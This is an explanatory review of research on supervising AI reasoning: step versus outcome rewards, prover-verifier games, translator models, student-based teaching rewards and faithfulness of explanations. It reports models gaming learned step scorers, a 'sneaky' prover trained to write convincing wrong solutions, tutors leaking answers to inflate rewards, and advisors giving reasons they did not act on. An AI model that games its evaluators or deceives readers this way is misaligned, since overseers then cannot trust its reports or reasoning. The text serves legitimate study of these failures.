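Uesato and colleagues compared the two kinds of supervision on grade-school word problems, using a model with 70 billion parameters. For each version of the model, they counted wrong answers and had annotators look for wrong steps in 200 solutions that reached the right answer. Some versions started from five worked examples in the prompt, and others from training on thousands of human-written solutions. The "outcome scorer" in the table is a model that learned, from final answers alone, to predict whether an attempt would succeed.

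| Starting point | Reward in training | Final choice among attempts | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples | Right answer | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Five examples | Right answer | Outcome scorer | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Five examples | Outcome scorer | Outcome scorer | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human solutions | None | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Human solutions | Step scorer | Step scorer | 12.9% | 3.8% |
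| Human solutions | Outcome scorer | Outcome scorer | 12.7% | 3.4% |

The first and fourth rows have almost the same share of wrong answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed that the model that learned only from right answers was much more likely to reach them by faulty reasoning.

The outcome scorer did about as well without human step labels. Its predictions agreed more closely with the annotators' step labels than with the outcomes it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues found this surprising and warned that it might be specific to their dataset. On simple arithmetic, detecting a bad step may be the easiest way to predict a wrong answer. The error rates are rough because annotators often disagreed. The 3.8% is the average of 0.5%, which counts only errors that both annotators saw, and 7.1%, which counts errors that either saw.

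Lightman and colleagues used harder competition problems and models based on GPT-4. They sampled many solutions to each problem and used a step scorer to choose one, which was right on 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from exams too recent to have been in the model's training data, the step scorer's choices were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome scorer and 61.3% for the most common answer.

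The two scorers had learned from different data, so the researchers also ran a controlled comparison with smaller models, using the large step scorer to supply the labels. Step labels again worked better than answer checks, partly because answer checks mark solutions like the garden one as good. Training the small models on the large scorer's single verdict for each whole solution worked better than answer checks but worse than step labels.

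Lightman and colleagues argued that process supervision is also more likely to produce reasoning people can interpret, since it encourages steps that people endorse. Their experiment could not test this because the step scorer only picked among finished solutions and never trained the model that wrote them.

### The case for supervising the process

The argument for process supervision goes beyond mathematics. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, gives two reasons to judge an AI system by how it works rather than by its results. (Ought is a research organisation that was developing AI tools for reviewing scientific literature.)

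The first reason is that results are often unavailable. Nobody can wait thirty years to learn whether a policy forecast was right before using it to train a model. People often trust work before seeing the result. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly because they understood the plan and the parts. A business advisor could learn from the profits that follow its decisions, or from a well-equipped supervisor's judgment of those decisions beforehand. The lender with one very large loan to decide can use only the supervisor's judgment.

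The second reason is that an advisor trained on results will eventually learn to game the way those results are measured. If the developer understands the role of each part of the system and trains each part only to do its own job well, there is no overall measure to game.

Both reasons depend on someone being able to divide a long task into short ones that each make sense alone. Stuhlmüller and Byun admit that training a whole system on one overall measure can almost always improve that measure, and that systems trained this way had already overtaken more structured ones in vision and language. The second reason also depends on the evaluator, because an advisor that cannot game the results may still be able to game the person or model that scores its steps.

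*Thoughts on process based supervision* notes that the idea is now also called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An overseer who thinks ahead decides how much to reward each step, and the AI gets no reward for what the step later brings about. Labels from sampled continuations break this rule because they score a step by what follows it. A developer who uses them is supervising outcomes again, just at more points in the reasoning.

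### Advisors that learn to please the step scorer

Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 made their largest gains in mathematics and code, where a program can check the result. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain that outcome rewards are appealing because a developer can score huge numbers of attempts without anyone reading them, while human evaluation becomes more expensive as the reasoning gets longer. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) adds that a learned step scorer brings back the "gameability and opacity" that automatic answer checks had removed. It proposes having a program check each step against a declared specification of its inputs and outputs. A step with the wrong form is unlikely to pass such a check, but step 2 of the garden solution presumably would, since it produces a number of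 metres as it should.

Palandye and colleagues found a similar gap with their program that matches calculations. They trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on school word problems. Accuracy reached 63.7% when they rewarded only steps and 53.8% when they rewarded only final answers. But on a sample of 45 questions, 22% of the step-trained model's solutions were logically well formed, compared with 40% of the answer-trained model's. The step-trained model wrote longer solutions that repeated themselves or contradicted earlier steps. Palandye and colleagues' abstract describes the step-trained model's reasoning as more valid, but their table shows the opposite. A mixture of 90% step reward and 10% answer reward raised the share of well-formed solutions to 60%, with an accuracy of 61.1%. The sample is small, but the result is a reason not to treat higher accuracy as evidence of better reasons,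 even when the reward is for steps.

Learned scorers can fail more badly. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) studied a common training method in which a model makes several attempts at each problem and learns from how each attempt's reward compares with the average. If every attempt fails, an answer check gives the model nothing to learn from. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all eight attempts about 66% of the time (0.95^8). Step scores could still give it something to learn from by showing which failed attempts were better.

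When Agrawal and colleagues replaced the answer check with the product of the step scores, the model learned to write text that scored well. On a set of hard problems, its step scores rose quickly while its share of right answers barely changed. It wrote tidy numbered steps and overused stock phrases, and in one example it received a high score despite a basic geometry mistake.

Their remedy is a gate that determines when the step scores count. If some attempts at a problem succeed and others fail, training uses only the answer check. If all of them fail, training uses the step scores instead. It credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps, then compares these sums across the attempts. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests for the smaller of their two models, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

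| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer check only | 24.8% |
| Answer check only, improved training method | 26.6% |
| Product of step scores, no gate | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores, with gate | 26.7% |
| Sums of later step scores, no gate | 21.7% |
| Sums of later step scores, with gate | 27.8% |

The gate accounts for most of the improvement, since adding it to the product of step scores raises accuracy from 10.0% to 26.7%. The benefit over answer checks alone is small, at 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points for Agrawal and colleagues' two models. The smaller model's gain shrinks to 1.2 points against the improved training method. The improvements of about 20% and 12% that they report are averages of relative gains.

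They also prove that raising or rescaling all the sums for a problem equally has no effect under the gated method. An advisor therefore gains nothing from a habit that raises the sum equally in every attempt. The proof does not cover padding only some attempts, which could still raise their sums if step scores are positive.

A scorer not used in training can reveal this kind of exploitation. On the hard problems, the model trained on the product of step scores averaged 0.51 from the scorer used in its training and 0.03 from a different scorer. The gated model averaged 0.20 from the training scorer and 0.14 from the other. Both models solved fewer than 2% of these problems, so the training scorer was giving high scores to solutions that were nearly all wrong.

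The gate has a serious drawback for anyone who wants better reasons. Step scores count only when every attempt has a wrong answer. The garden solution has a right answer, so its bad step can never lower its reward. The gate also needs an answer key, which the long-range questions in Ought's argument lack.

### Learning to check steps from outcomes alone

If developers have answer keys but few step labels, they may still be able to train a good step checker. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to read a solution, write an assessment, label each step as valid or not, and give a verdict on the whole solution. The model received a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and nothing for its step labels.

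The method was tested on finding the first wrong step in mathematics solutions, or recognising that there was none. Training on only 3,200 examples raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100. GPT-5.4, with no special training, scored 79.4. When both started from the same version of the small model, this method reached 77.7 and a method based on sampled continuations reached 61.7.

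The written assessment was essential. When the researchers had the model give labels directly, training improved its step checking by only 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 when it wrote an assessment first. Their theory explains why training on verdicts can improve step checking at all. The amount of information about the steps in the written assessment is at least

(uncertainty about the verdict at first glance) − (uncertainty due to the checker's errors) − (uncertainty about the verdict that remains once every step's validity is known).

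Suppose a solution looks equally likely to be right or wrong at first glance, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If the checker's verdicts are wrong 5% of the time, the second term is about 0.29 bits. If knowing which steps are valid leaves 0.1 bits of doubt about the verdict, the assessment must contain at least 0.61 bits of information about the steps.

The guarantee weakens when verdicts depend less on individual steps. Fan and colleagues also tested models that carry out tasks with software tools, where an attempt can fail because of something the model never did. On these tasks, the checkers' accuracy at finding the first error improved by only 2.5 to 5.4 points. One older model learned a shortcut on the mathematics problems, and its verdicts kept improving while its step checking peaked early and then got worse.

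This result is compatible with Yu and colleagues' earlier finding that rewarding an advisor only for right answers can make its reasoning less informative. A checker usually has to examine the steps to judge someone else's solution, whereas an advisor can often reach an easy answer without writing out any useful steps. But a checker that noticed the mistake in step 2 of the garden solution and concluded that the answer was wrong would still lose its reward, so training could teach it to overlook harmless-looking mistakes like this one.

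### Steps that work but that nobody can follow

Fan and colleagues object to continuation-based labels because a step can lead to the right answer without being correct. A step can also be correct and useful to a model without being readable. Suppose the advisor replaces the first two steps of the garden solution with the single line "16". A model continuing from there will probably still reach $100, so the line gets a high label although it explains nothing. If the continuing model is a copy of the advisor, it may even be able to use shorthand that no person could interpret.

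Clear writing may go unrewarded. A sentence explaining that a fence follows the perimeter would help a pupil, but it cannot raise the label if all eight continuations succeed without it. Continuation-based labels therefore give an advisor no reason to be readable, and they favour unreadable steps whenever those make the right answer more likely.

Rewarding a model only for correct answers can make its reasoning harder to follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model from the GPT-4 family this way on school word problems. Its solutions grew longer and began solving each problem in several ways. Later in training they became largely unintelligible, though many still ended in the right answer. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games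 improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), they made nearly twice as many errors on heavily optimised solutions as on less optimised ones.

### A small verifier and two kinds of prover

Kirchner and colleagues wanted to reward legibility, which is how easily a weaker reader can check a solution correctly. In their game, the advisor is called the prover and the judge is a much smaller model called the verifier. Ideally, the prover always writes correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and no similar model can write an incorrect solution that the verifier accepts.

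The prover plays two roles, depending on its instructions. As the helpful prover, it should write correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. As the sneaky prover, it should write convincing solutions with wrong answers. Training alternates between two phases:

1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using known answers and a mixture of solutions from all earlier rounds.
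2. The prover learns to earn reward from that verifier in both roles.

The prover's reward depends on v, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for other attempts at the same problem. If v is positive, the helpful prover receives v for a right answer and −v for a wrong one, while the sneaky prover receives the opposite. If v is zero or negative, the reward is −1 in either role. A helpful prover is therefore penalized more for a correct solution with a v of zero or less (−1) than for a wrong one with a v of 0.8 (−0.8).

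A version that always put correctness first worked worse, although it seems more sensible. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that its two roles developed different writing styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

The sneaky prover gives the verifier difficult examples to learn from. One problem asks for the age of Shawna's father, who is five times as old as Shawna. She is three times as old as Aliya, who is 3, so the answer is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover multiplied 5 by 9 and got 36. By the third, it made Shawna 3 × 5 = 15 years old and her father 5 × 15 = 75. The later solution's arithmetic is correct, and its only error is misreading the question. Once the verifier trains on such solutions, the same trick stops working and the prover has to find another.

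This verifier keeps learning from its mistakes, unlike the judge in Kenton and colleagues' debate training, which never changed. But the verifier reads one solution at a time, without a critic.

The method worked when the verifier's initial training used roughly 60 to 1,000 times less computing power than the prover's. Training became unstable when the verifier was 10,000 times smaller than the prover. When the two were the same size, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, and the verifier did not become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause, but the result fits the idea that legibility has to be tested on a reader weaker than the writer.

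### Whether people could check the solutions

In the main human test, 75 paid contractors gave 15,983 judgments, with a limit of 45 seconds each. They saw balanced numbers of right and wrong solutions and did not learn whether their judgments were correct. As the helpful prover went through successive rounds of training, the contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, it solved many more problems than the starting model, which had learned from human-written mathematics, and its solutions were about as easy to check.

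This is good evidence that training against a small model can preserve legibility for people. It does not show that the method can make solutions clearer than ordinary human-style writing, since the final prover only matched the starting model. The sneaky solutions also seemed to become harder for people to reject, but that finding comes from a pilot study whose ten participants saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness could have affected the results.

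An alternative reward based only on the verifier's score did not significantly improve people's accuracy across rounds. That comparison comes from the same pilot, so it is only weak evidence that the sneaky role is necessary.

Legibility in this sense is meant to help readers catch errors. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish it from explaining how the model actually reasoned, and they did not test whether readers could solve the next problem themselves. Their method needs known answers in training, and they used only one set of fairly easy problems. They hope that legibility learned on problems with known answers will carry over to subjects without answer keys, but they did not test this.

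### The cost in accuracy, and a separate translator

OpenAI reports that training the prover to write legible solutions gave only half the accuracy gain of training it on correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts accuracy at 60% for the legible prover and 80% for the one trained only on correctness. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax.

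Kirchner and colleagues suggested that the tax might arise because a model works out its answer in the same text that the verifier has to check, so any pressure to be readable may limit how it solves the problem. They proposed letting one model solve the problem in whatever way works best and training a second to rewrite the result for readers. This would also avoid putting pressure on the solver's own reasoning, since such pressure might teach a model to hide its intentions.

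Kim and Lee built such a system from small open models. They first trained a solver for accuracy and then kept it fixed. They trained a translator to rewrite the solver's solutions, either faithfully or, in a "sneaky" role, to argue for a wrong answer. A smaller verifier judged the results. The solver answered 57.0% of test problems correctly, and the translated solutions were correct on 56.9%. A single prover trained in their version of the original game answered 22.3% correctly.

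The tax almost disappears by design, because the translator loses reward if it changes the solver's answer. The comparison with 22.3% may also overstate the new method's advantage. Kim and Lee acknowledge that their single prover could not reason before writing its proof, which could be another main cause of its low accuracy.

"Faithful" here means only that the translation ends with the same answer as the solver's solution. The translator kept the answer 99.8% of the time, but it could replace the solver's derivation with a completely different one.

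A greater concern is what the translator does when the solver is wrong, which happens on about 43% of the problems. In Kim and Lee's theoretical game, the faithful translator gets a higher reward for a convincing rewrite whether or not the solver's answer is right. They note in their proof that when the answer is wrong, both translators are trying to trick the verifier.

The reward they used in practice was meant to discourage this, but does so only weakly. They sampled four rewrites at a time and measured how many standard deviations each one's verifier score was from the average. When the solver's answer is wrong, the translator loses 2 points for a below-average rewrite. For an above-average rewrite, it loses points equal to the number of standard deviations above the average, which is at most about 1.7 with four rewrites. The translator therefore always does better when the verifier finds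 its rewrite of a wrong answer more convincing than average rather than less.

Protection against wrong answers thus depends on the verifier, which learns to reject them. A person who reads the translation without the verifier's score lacks that protection, and may find a wrong answer more believable after the rewrite. Kim and Lee did not test this with people. They report that the translations generally became shorter and more structured, which could help readers find mistakes or just make the mistakes look tidier. To find out, researchers would need to show people the same right and wrong answers with the solver's original text and with the translation, and compare how often they reject the wrong ones.

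## Rewarding an advisor for what a student model learns

A reader can check a solution without learning to solve the next problem, so a developer who wants an advisor to teach can reward it for how much a student improves. The reward is the student's score after reading the advisor's explanation minus its score before. Training takes many thousands of explanations, too many to test on people, so the student is usually another language model.

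A student model only has to answer questions, not judge whether an explanation is good, and a program can mark its answers. An advisor therefore gains nothing by sounding convincing unless the student's answers improve. But an advisor can also improve those answers without teaching the student anything, and how easily it can do this depends on the test.

### What the student has to do after reading

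In the garden problem from the previous section, enclosing a square garden with 4-metre sides costs $100. The easiest test for the student is the same question again, with the explanation still in view. An advisor can help the student pass by writing "The answer is $100", which the student copies. The student's score then rises even though the advisor conveyed no reasoning, a problem called answer leakage.

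A harder test still shows the student the explanation but changes the question, perhaps to a garden with 5-metre sides, which costs $120 to enclose. Knowing that the first garden cost $100 no longer helps. This test also exposes the faulty solution that used the garden's area, which now gives $145. However, the student can still copy the explanation's steps and swap the numbers.

In the most demanding test, the developer trains the student on a large batch of explanations, which changes the student's parameters, and then gives it new problems without explanations. This comes closest to measuring transfer, but it is far too slow to repeat for every explanation an advisor writes during training. A practical compromise is to reward the advisor using a faster test and retrain students only at the end, to check whether the faster test rewarded the right thing.

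### A teacher that starts from the answer

Developers often train a small model on reasoning that a stronger model wrote, a process called distillation. The stronger model usually learned to reason from rewards for correct answers, which did not reward it for writing anything a student could learn from. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, trained a model to teach. Their teacher sees both the problem and its solution and only has to write an explanation that connects them, so it can learn from problems it cannot solve itself.

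The teacher's reward has two parts:

reward = (how likely the student finds the solution) − 3 × (how implausible the student finds the explanation)

For the first part, the student reads the problem and the explanation. A program then averages the log probabilities the student gives to the tokens (words or parts of words) of the correct solution.

For the second part, the program compares two predictions of each token in the explanation. The teacher is given the solution, while the student is given only the problem and the explanation so far. The program measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two predictions are identical. If the teacher assigns probability 1 to the next token, the divergence is minus the logarithm of the student's probability for that token.

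One bad token in a long text can have little effect on the average, so each part also includes a hundredth of its worst value. That value is the log probability of the least likely solution token in the first part and the largest gap in the second.

The table applies the formula to the garden problem with invented probabilities. For simplicity, it treats each sentence as one token, assumes the teacher is certain of every sentence, and leaves out the worst values.

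| Explanation | Student's probability of $100 after reading | Student's probability of each sentence | First part alone | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The answer is $100." | 99% | 10% | −0.01 | −6.9 |
| Four sentences the student finds natural | 90% | 80% each | −0.11 | −0.8 |
| Four sentences, one with a surprising but necessary idea | 98% | 80%, 80%, 80%, 1% | −0.02 | −4.0 |

If the reward had only its first part, the advisor would earn the most by leaking the answer. The second part makes leaking the worst choice, because a student who has seen only the question would rarely begin by stating the answer.

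However, the penalty also applies to a necessary idea that the student would not have expected, which may be just what the student needs to learn. The teacher can reduce the penalty by leading up to the idea in smaller steps. The penalty also doesn't rule out plausible mistakes. If the student finds it natural to use the garden's area, an explanation that uses the area can score as well as a correct one, because it also arrives at $100.

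### What students learned from the explanations

Cetin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter teacher and had it explain about 17,000 mathematics and coding problems. They trained new students on these explanations and tested them on other problems. Students in the comparison pipeline learned from explanations of the same problems that the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-R1 wrote and another model tidied up. The table gives the percentage of questions that 7-billion-parameter students answered correctly. AIME and MATH contain competition mathematics problems, and GPQA contains difficult science questions.

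| Explanations used to train the student | AIME 2024 | MATH 500 | GPQA Diamond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 74.2 | 33.3 | 39.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1's, tidied up | 20.0 | 82.0 | 37.8 | 46.6 |
| Teacher's, full reward | 23.3 | 82.8 | 42.4 | 49.5 |
| Teacher's, no penalty for implausibility | 6.7 | 63.8 | 31.8 | 34.1 |
| Teacher's, no worst values | 23.3 | 79.0 | 40.0 | 47.4 |

Without the penalty for implausibility, the teacher learned to repeat the solution instead of explaining it. Student models trained on its output did worse than the model they started from. Removing the worst values did less harm, but the explanations were almost twice as long as DeepSeek-R1's and repeated many steps.

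Larger students, with 32 billion parameters, scored 66.7% on AIME 2024 with the teacher's explanations and 63.3% with DeepSeek-R1's. The lead on this exam is weak evidence at either size, because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems and each student attempted each problem once, so the difference is one correct answer. The advantage was larger when students trained on only 1,000 examples. The smaller students then averaged 47.4% with the teacher's explanations and 42.4% with DeepSeek-R1's, while the larger ones averaged 71.4% and 65.6%.

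The teacher did at least as well as a model about a hundred times its size, which is more impressive. It had some help from that model, though, because before reinforcement learning it was trained on explanations from the comparison pipeline. The student model that graded it had also been trained on them.

The reward comes from testing the student on the same question with the explanation in view, which is the easiest test to cheat. Cetin and colleagues therefore checked whether the reward predicted what students would learn from retraining. They took 16 explanations of each problem, written before the teacher's reinforcement learning, and ranked them by reward. They then trained 16 students, each on the explanations at one rank. Students who got higher-ranked explanations generally did better on new problems, with a correlation above 0.89. This relationship could break down once a teacher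 is trained to maximize the reward, as it did when the researchers removed the penalty, but the results with the full reward suggest that it mostly held.

The method needs a known solution to every problem. If that solution is wrong, the teacher earns its reward by making the wrong answer seem natural, much like Kim and Lee's translator. The explanation also can't show how the advisor found the answer, because the teacher had the answer from the start.

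### Tutors that give the answer away

A tutor can adapt to a student over several turns, but it also has more chances to leak the answer. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) describes a tutor trained by reinforcement learning on a simulated student. The reward depended partly on whether the student could solve the same problem after the conversation, with the conversation still visible. The tutor could easily raise that part of the reward by giving away the solution, so the developers also had to penalize leaks. The tutor's behaviour then depended on how they balanced the student's success against the penalty.

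Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, changed the test instead. They paired each of 8,671 problems with a variant that had different numbers or a different story but the same structure. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Before any tutoring, the student model, Llama-3.1-8B, attempts the variant 16 times.
2. The tutor and the student discuss the original problem for up to 22 turns.
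3. A program replaces everything the tutor said with a placeholder, and the student attempts the variant 16 more times with only its own side of the conversation in view.

The reward is the increase in the student's success rate divided by the most it could have improved. If the student solves the variant in 4 of 16 attempts before tutoring and 10 of 16 afterwards, its success rate rises from 25% to 62.5%. The reward is then (0.625 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or 0.5, which a discount for long conversations can reduce.

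These changes removed the advantage of giving away the solution, but the tutor still did so in 61% of conversations when it was rewarded only for what the student learned. The student gained about as much as from tutors that didn't give the solution away. Macina and colleagues conclude that training does not remove a behaviour that is not penalised. Hiding the tutor's words may also not fully prevent leaks, because the student can repeat them in its own turn.

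The researchers therefore had another model read each conversation. If the tutor said anything false or gave away the solution, it received a fixed penalty instead of the reward for the student's gain. This method again relies on a model's fallible judgment, but checking for these two faults is a narrower task than rating how good the teaching was. The same settings worked for tutors with 4 billion to 27 billion parameters.

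The researchers compared the tutors with human teachers by giving the tutors recorded mathematics lessons that stopped partway through. A separate scoring model rated the largest tutor's next reply above the human teacher's 89% of the time after training, up from 82% before. The smallest tutor's figure rose from 30% to 78%. These are a model's ratings of single replies, so they are only indirect evidence that a pupil would learn more.

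Training also changed how the tutors taught. The largest tutor more than doubled how often it pushed students to justify their answers, although this was not part of the reward. But it largely stopped using methods that withdraw support, such as setting independent work. Those methods help students over several lessons, and the reward covered only one conversation about one problem. Rewarding a tutor for what students learn can therefore train it out of good teaching if the students are tested too early.

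A tutor also has to work out what the student is missing. *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models do this, using a map of points joined by links. A learner who knew only some of the links chose a route to collect rewards, and a model then revealed one link to help the learner find a better route. Most models' choices fitted a calculation that infers from the route which links the learner probably doesn't know. Asking the models to list three such links before teaching did not reliably improve their choices and sometimes made them worse, although a similar exercise had helped people. Many models may therefore already be able to tailor an explanation, at least for a learner this predictable, and may need an incentive to do it.

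### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Tests on models cannot show that people would learn from the same material. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested both models and people. They studied AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess better than any person. They looked for ideas in its network that human players might not know, kept those that another network could learn, and tried to teach these to four grandmasters.

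They represented each concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. To find one, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with worse lines it had considered, then looked for a simple direction along which the chosen line scored higher at every step. They used other positions with the same pattern as puzzles for that concept, with AlphaZero's moves as the solutions.

The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version on fewer than 20% of a concept's puzzles. The researchers trained it on some of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, since practice with any strong moves might help. The student learned faster from the concept's puzzles. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts. A further check removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts because they were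 not specific enough to AlphaZero's games as opposed to human games.

The grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first solved puzzles without help. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. They had to learn the concepts from examples alone, without written explanations or names for them.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
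|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before studying and 24 of 51 (47%) afterwards. Performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved its bishop two squares further than the natural developing move to provoke a pawn advance. The advance created a small weakness that made a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster who missed this idea solved none of the concept's four puzzles before studying and two of four afterwards.

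The study is small and has no control group of grandmasters who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, a comparison the researchers did run with the student network. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but argue that players this strong already search for such moves.

### When the student is unlike the reader

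The grandmasters saw only concepts that the student network had already learned, so the study cannot show whether a network's learning predicts a person's. Testing this would require also teaching people some concepts the network failed to learn. The lack of such evidence is the main weakness of student-based rewards.

A student model may learn from text that teaches a person nothing. The leaking teacher in Cetin and colleagues' experiment exploited language models' tendency to repeat what they have just read. Cetin and colleagues also cite Dacheng Li and others, who argue that when a weaker model learns from example reasoning, the structure of the reasoning may matter more than its correctness. If so, an advisor could earn much of its reward for structure. A person who studied well-structured but wrong reasoning would probably learn the wrong method.

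The penalty for implausible steps has a related problem, because it measures how likely a step is under a particular model. In Cetin and colleagues' experiments, the teacher and its students were all Qwen models. The penalty may therefore miss phrasing that is common in a Qwen model's output but puzzles a pupil, and it may penalize a step that a pupil finds obvious.

A student model can also fail where a person would succeed. A pupil might understand the garden problem from a sketch of the fence, but a student model that reads only text couldn't use it. Even a clear written explanation earns no reward if the student is too weak to use it, or so strong that it would have solved the problem anyway. Macina and colleagues excluded variants that their student almost always or almost never solved. This keeps the reward informative for that student but may remove problems that people could learn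 from.

People also get tired and stop reading. Cetin and colleagues' teacher wrote explanations that were on average 39% longer than DeepSeek-R1's, often because it added other ways of checking the answer. The extra checks may have helped the student models, but a person might not reach them.

*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a survey of AI tutoring, warns that an easily exploited simulated student can reward a tutor for the wrong thing without anyone noticing. Testing the explanations on a different student model would reveal tricks that work on only one model, but not tricks that work on language models in general.

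Another approach is to train the simulated student to behave more like a person. *StudentSim* (2026) tested this with chess tutors. A simulated student read the tutor's guidance and revised its move, and the tutor's reward depended on the quality of the new move. One tutor was paired with a model trained to simulate chess students, and another with GPT-5.4 prompted to play the student. People rated the first tutor higher for accuracy, guidance and fitting its advice to the student. They judged 71.6% of the second tutor's responses free of misleading errors. These ratings support using a more realistic simulator, but they don't show whether anyone played better after reading the advice.

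### Putting people in the student's place

Paul Christiano proposed "learning the prior", a scheme in which people use the explanation themselves. Beth Barnes (2021) gives a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*. Developers search for written notes that help people make good predictions, rather than training an advisor to explain its answers. They then use only those predictions.

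In Barnes's example, developers have labelled photos of dogs, and every husky in them happens to be standing on snow. A neural network might learn that a white foreground means a husky and then fail to recognise a husky on grass. People would find that rule absurd, but they may not know the breeds or have time to study all the photos. The search combines people's sense of what is plausible with a computer's ability to go through all the data. It looks for the notes z that give the highest value of

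log prior(z) + the sum, over all labelled photos, of log P(correct label | photo, z).

The prior is the probability a person assigns to the notes being true before seeing the data. P is the probability a person assigns to the correct label if they accept the notes. The table uses invented numbers for 100 photos, each equally likely to show a husky or another breed.

| Notes | Log prior | Log probability of the 100 labels | Total |
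|---|---|---|---|
| A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf | −2.3 (1 in 10) | −5.1 (95% each) | −7.4 |
| A husky is any dog standing on snow | −9.2 (1 in 10,000) | −5.1 (95% each) | −14.3 |
| A list of the correct label for every photo | −69.3 (1 in 2^100) | 0 (100% each) | −69.3 |

The first two notes work equally well on the labelled photos, so the choice between them depends on the prior. The prior also guards against answer leakage. A list of labels gives perfect predictions for the labelled photos, but that exact list would have seemed unlikely beforehand, and it doesn't help with new photos.

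People cannot judge every set of notes that a search might try, so developers train models to imitate human judgments of how plausible the notes are and which label fits a photo given the notes. The search uses these models, and the developers retrain them on new human judgments as the notes change. Once the search finds good notes, people use them to label a sample of the new photos. A final model learns from those labels and labels the remaining photos.

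This arrangement makes the notes the basis for the predictions, whereas an ordinary advisor can reach an answer one way and explain it another. It also rewards only what people can use. But the models that imitate people may misjudge notes unlike any that people have judged, and a search for high scores could select notes that the models overrate.

The biggest difficulty is that useful notes may be too long to read. A text that conveyed everything a vision model has learned about dogs would be enormous. Barnes hopes that debate, or a similar method, could help people find the parts that matter for each question. A person might then label a photo correctly after reading a few lines of the notes, without understanding them as a whole. Finding good long texts is also hard because the developer cannot calculate which small changes in wording would improve them, the way training algorithms can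 for a network's parameters.

Barnes suggests that the notes could instead be a neural network with written labels on its parts. People could then use a part labelled "detects dog ears" without knowing how it works. But the labels could be wrong. Calling a snow detector a husky detector would work equally well on the original photos, so people would have to notice that it responds only to snow and not to ears, tail or coat. They might miss such an error in a subject like protein folding, where they have no comparable intuition.

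The scheme is still largely an idea. Barnes calls it more of a research proposal than an algorithm, and *Notes on Learning the Prior* says that a lot still needed working out. Even with good notes, people looking for the listed features may recognise dogs less accurately than a network trained directly on the photos.

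## Testing whether the stated reasons are the ones the advisor acted on

An explanation can be true, clear and instructive even if the advisor didn't use it to reach its answer. Suppose a lender asks whether a firm will default and adds, "I think this one will survive." The advisor agrees because of that remark, then defends its answer with accurate facts about the firm's cash and debts. The lender can check every fact and still not learn that the advisor would have predicted default if the lender had sounded pessimistic.

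The advisor's actual reasons don't always matter. A valid proof is valid however the advisor found it, and an input that crashes a program shows a bug whatever led the advisor to try it. But the reasons do matter when the judge can't check part of the argument. The lender can look up the firm's cash but has to trust the advisor's judgment that the cash outweighs the debts. If the advisor is only repeating the lender's own remark, that judgment adds no evidence, and the lender will count its own opinion twice.

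Whether the stated reasons are the ones the advisor acted on matters more if the lender plans to consult it again. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recall a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. The explanation that it was going for the coin would have fit every game until someone moved the coin. Similarly, an advisor that secretly marks down applicants from one district could cite low income in each refusal, and no single explanation would look wrong.

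### Predicting the answer to an altered question

*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) calls an explanation faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning of the underlying model". Nobody has a list of the model's true reasons to compare an explanation with, so many tests instead measure counterfactual simulatability, which is how well the explanation lets an observer predict the advisor's output on altered inputs.

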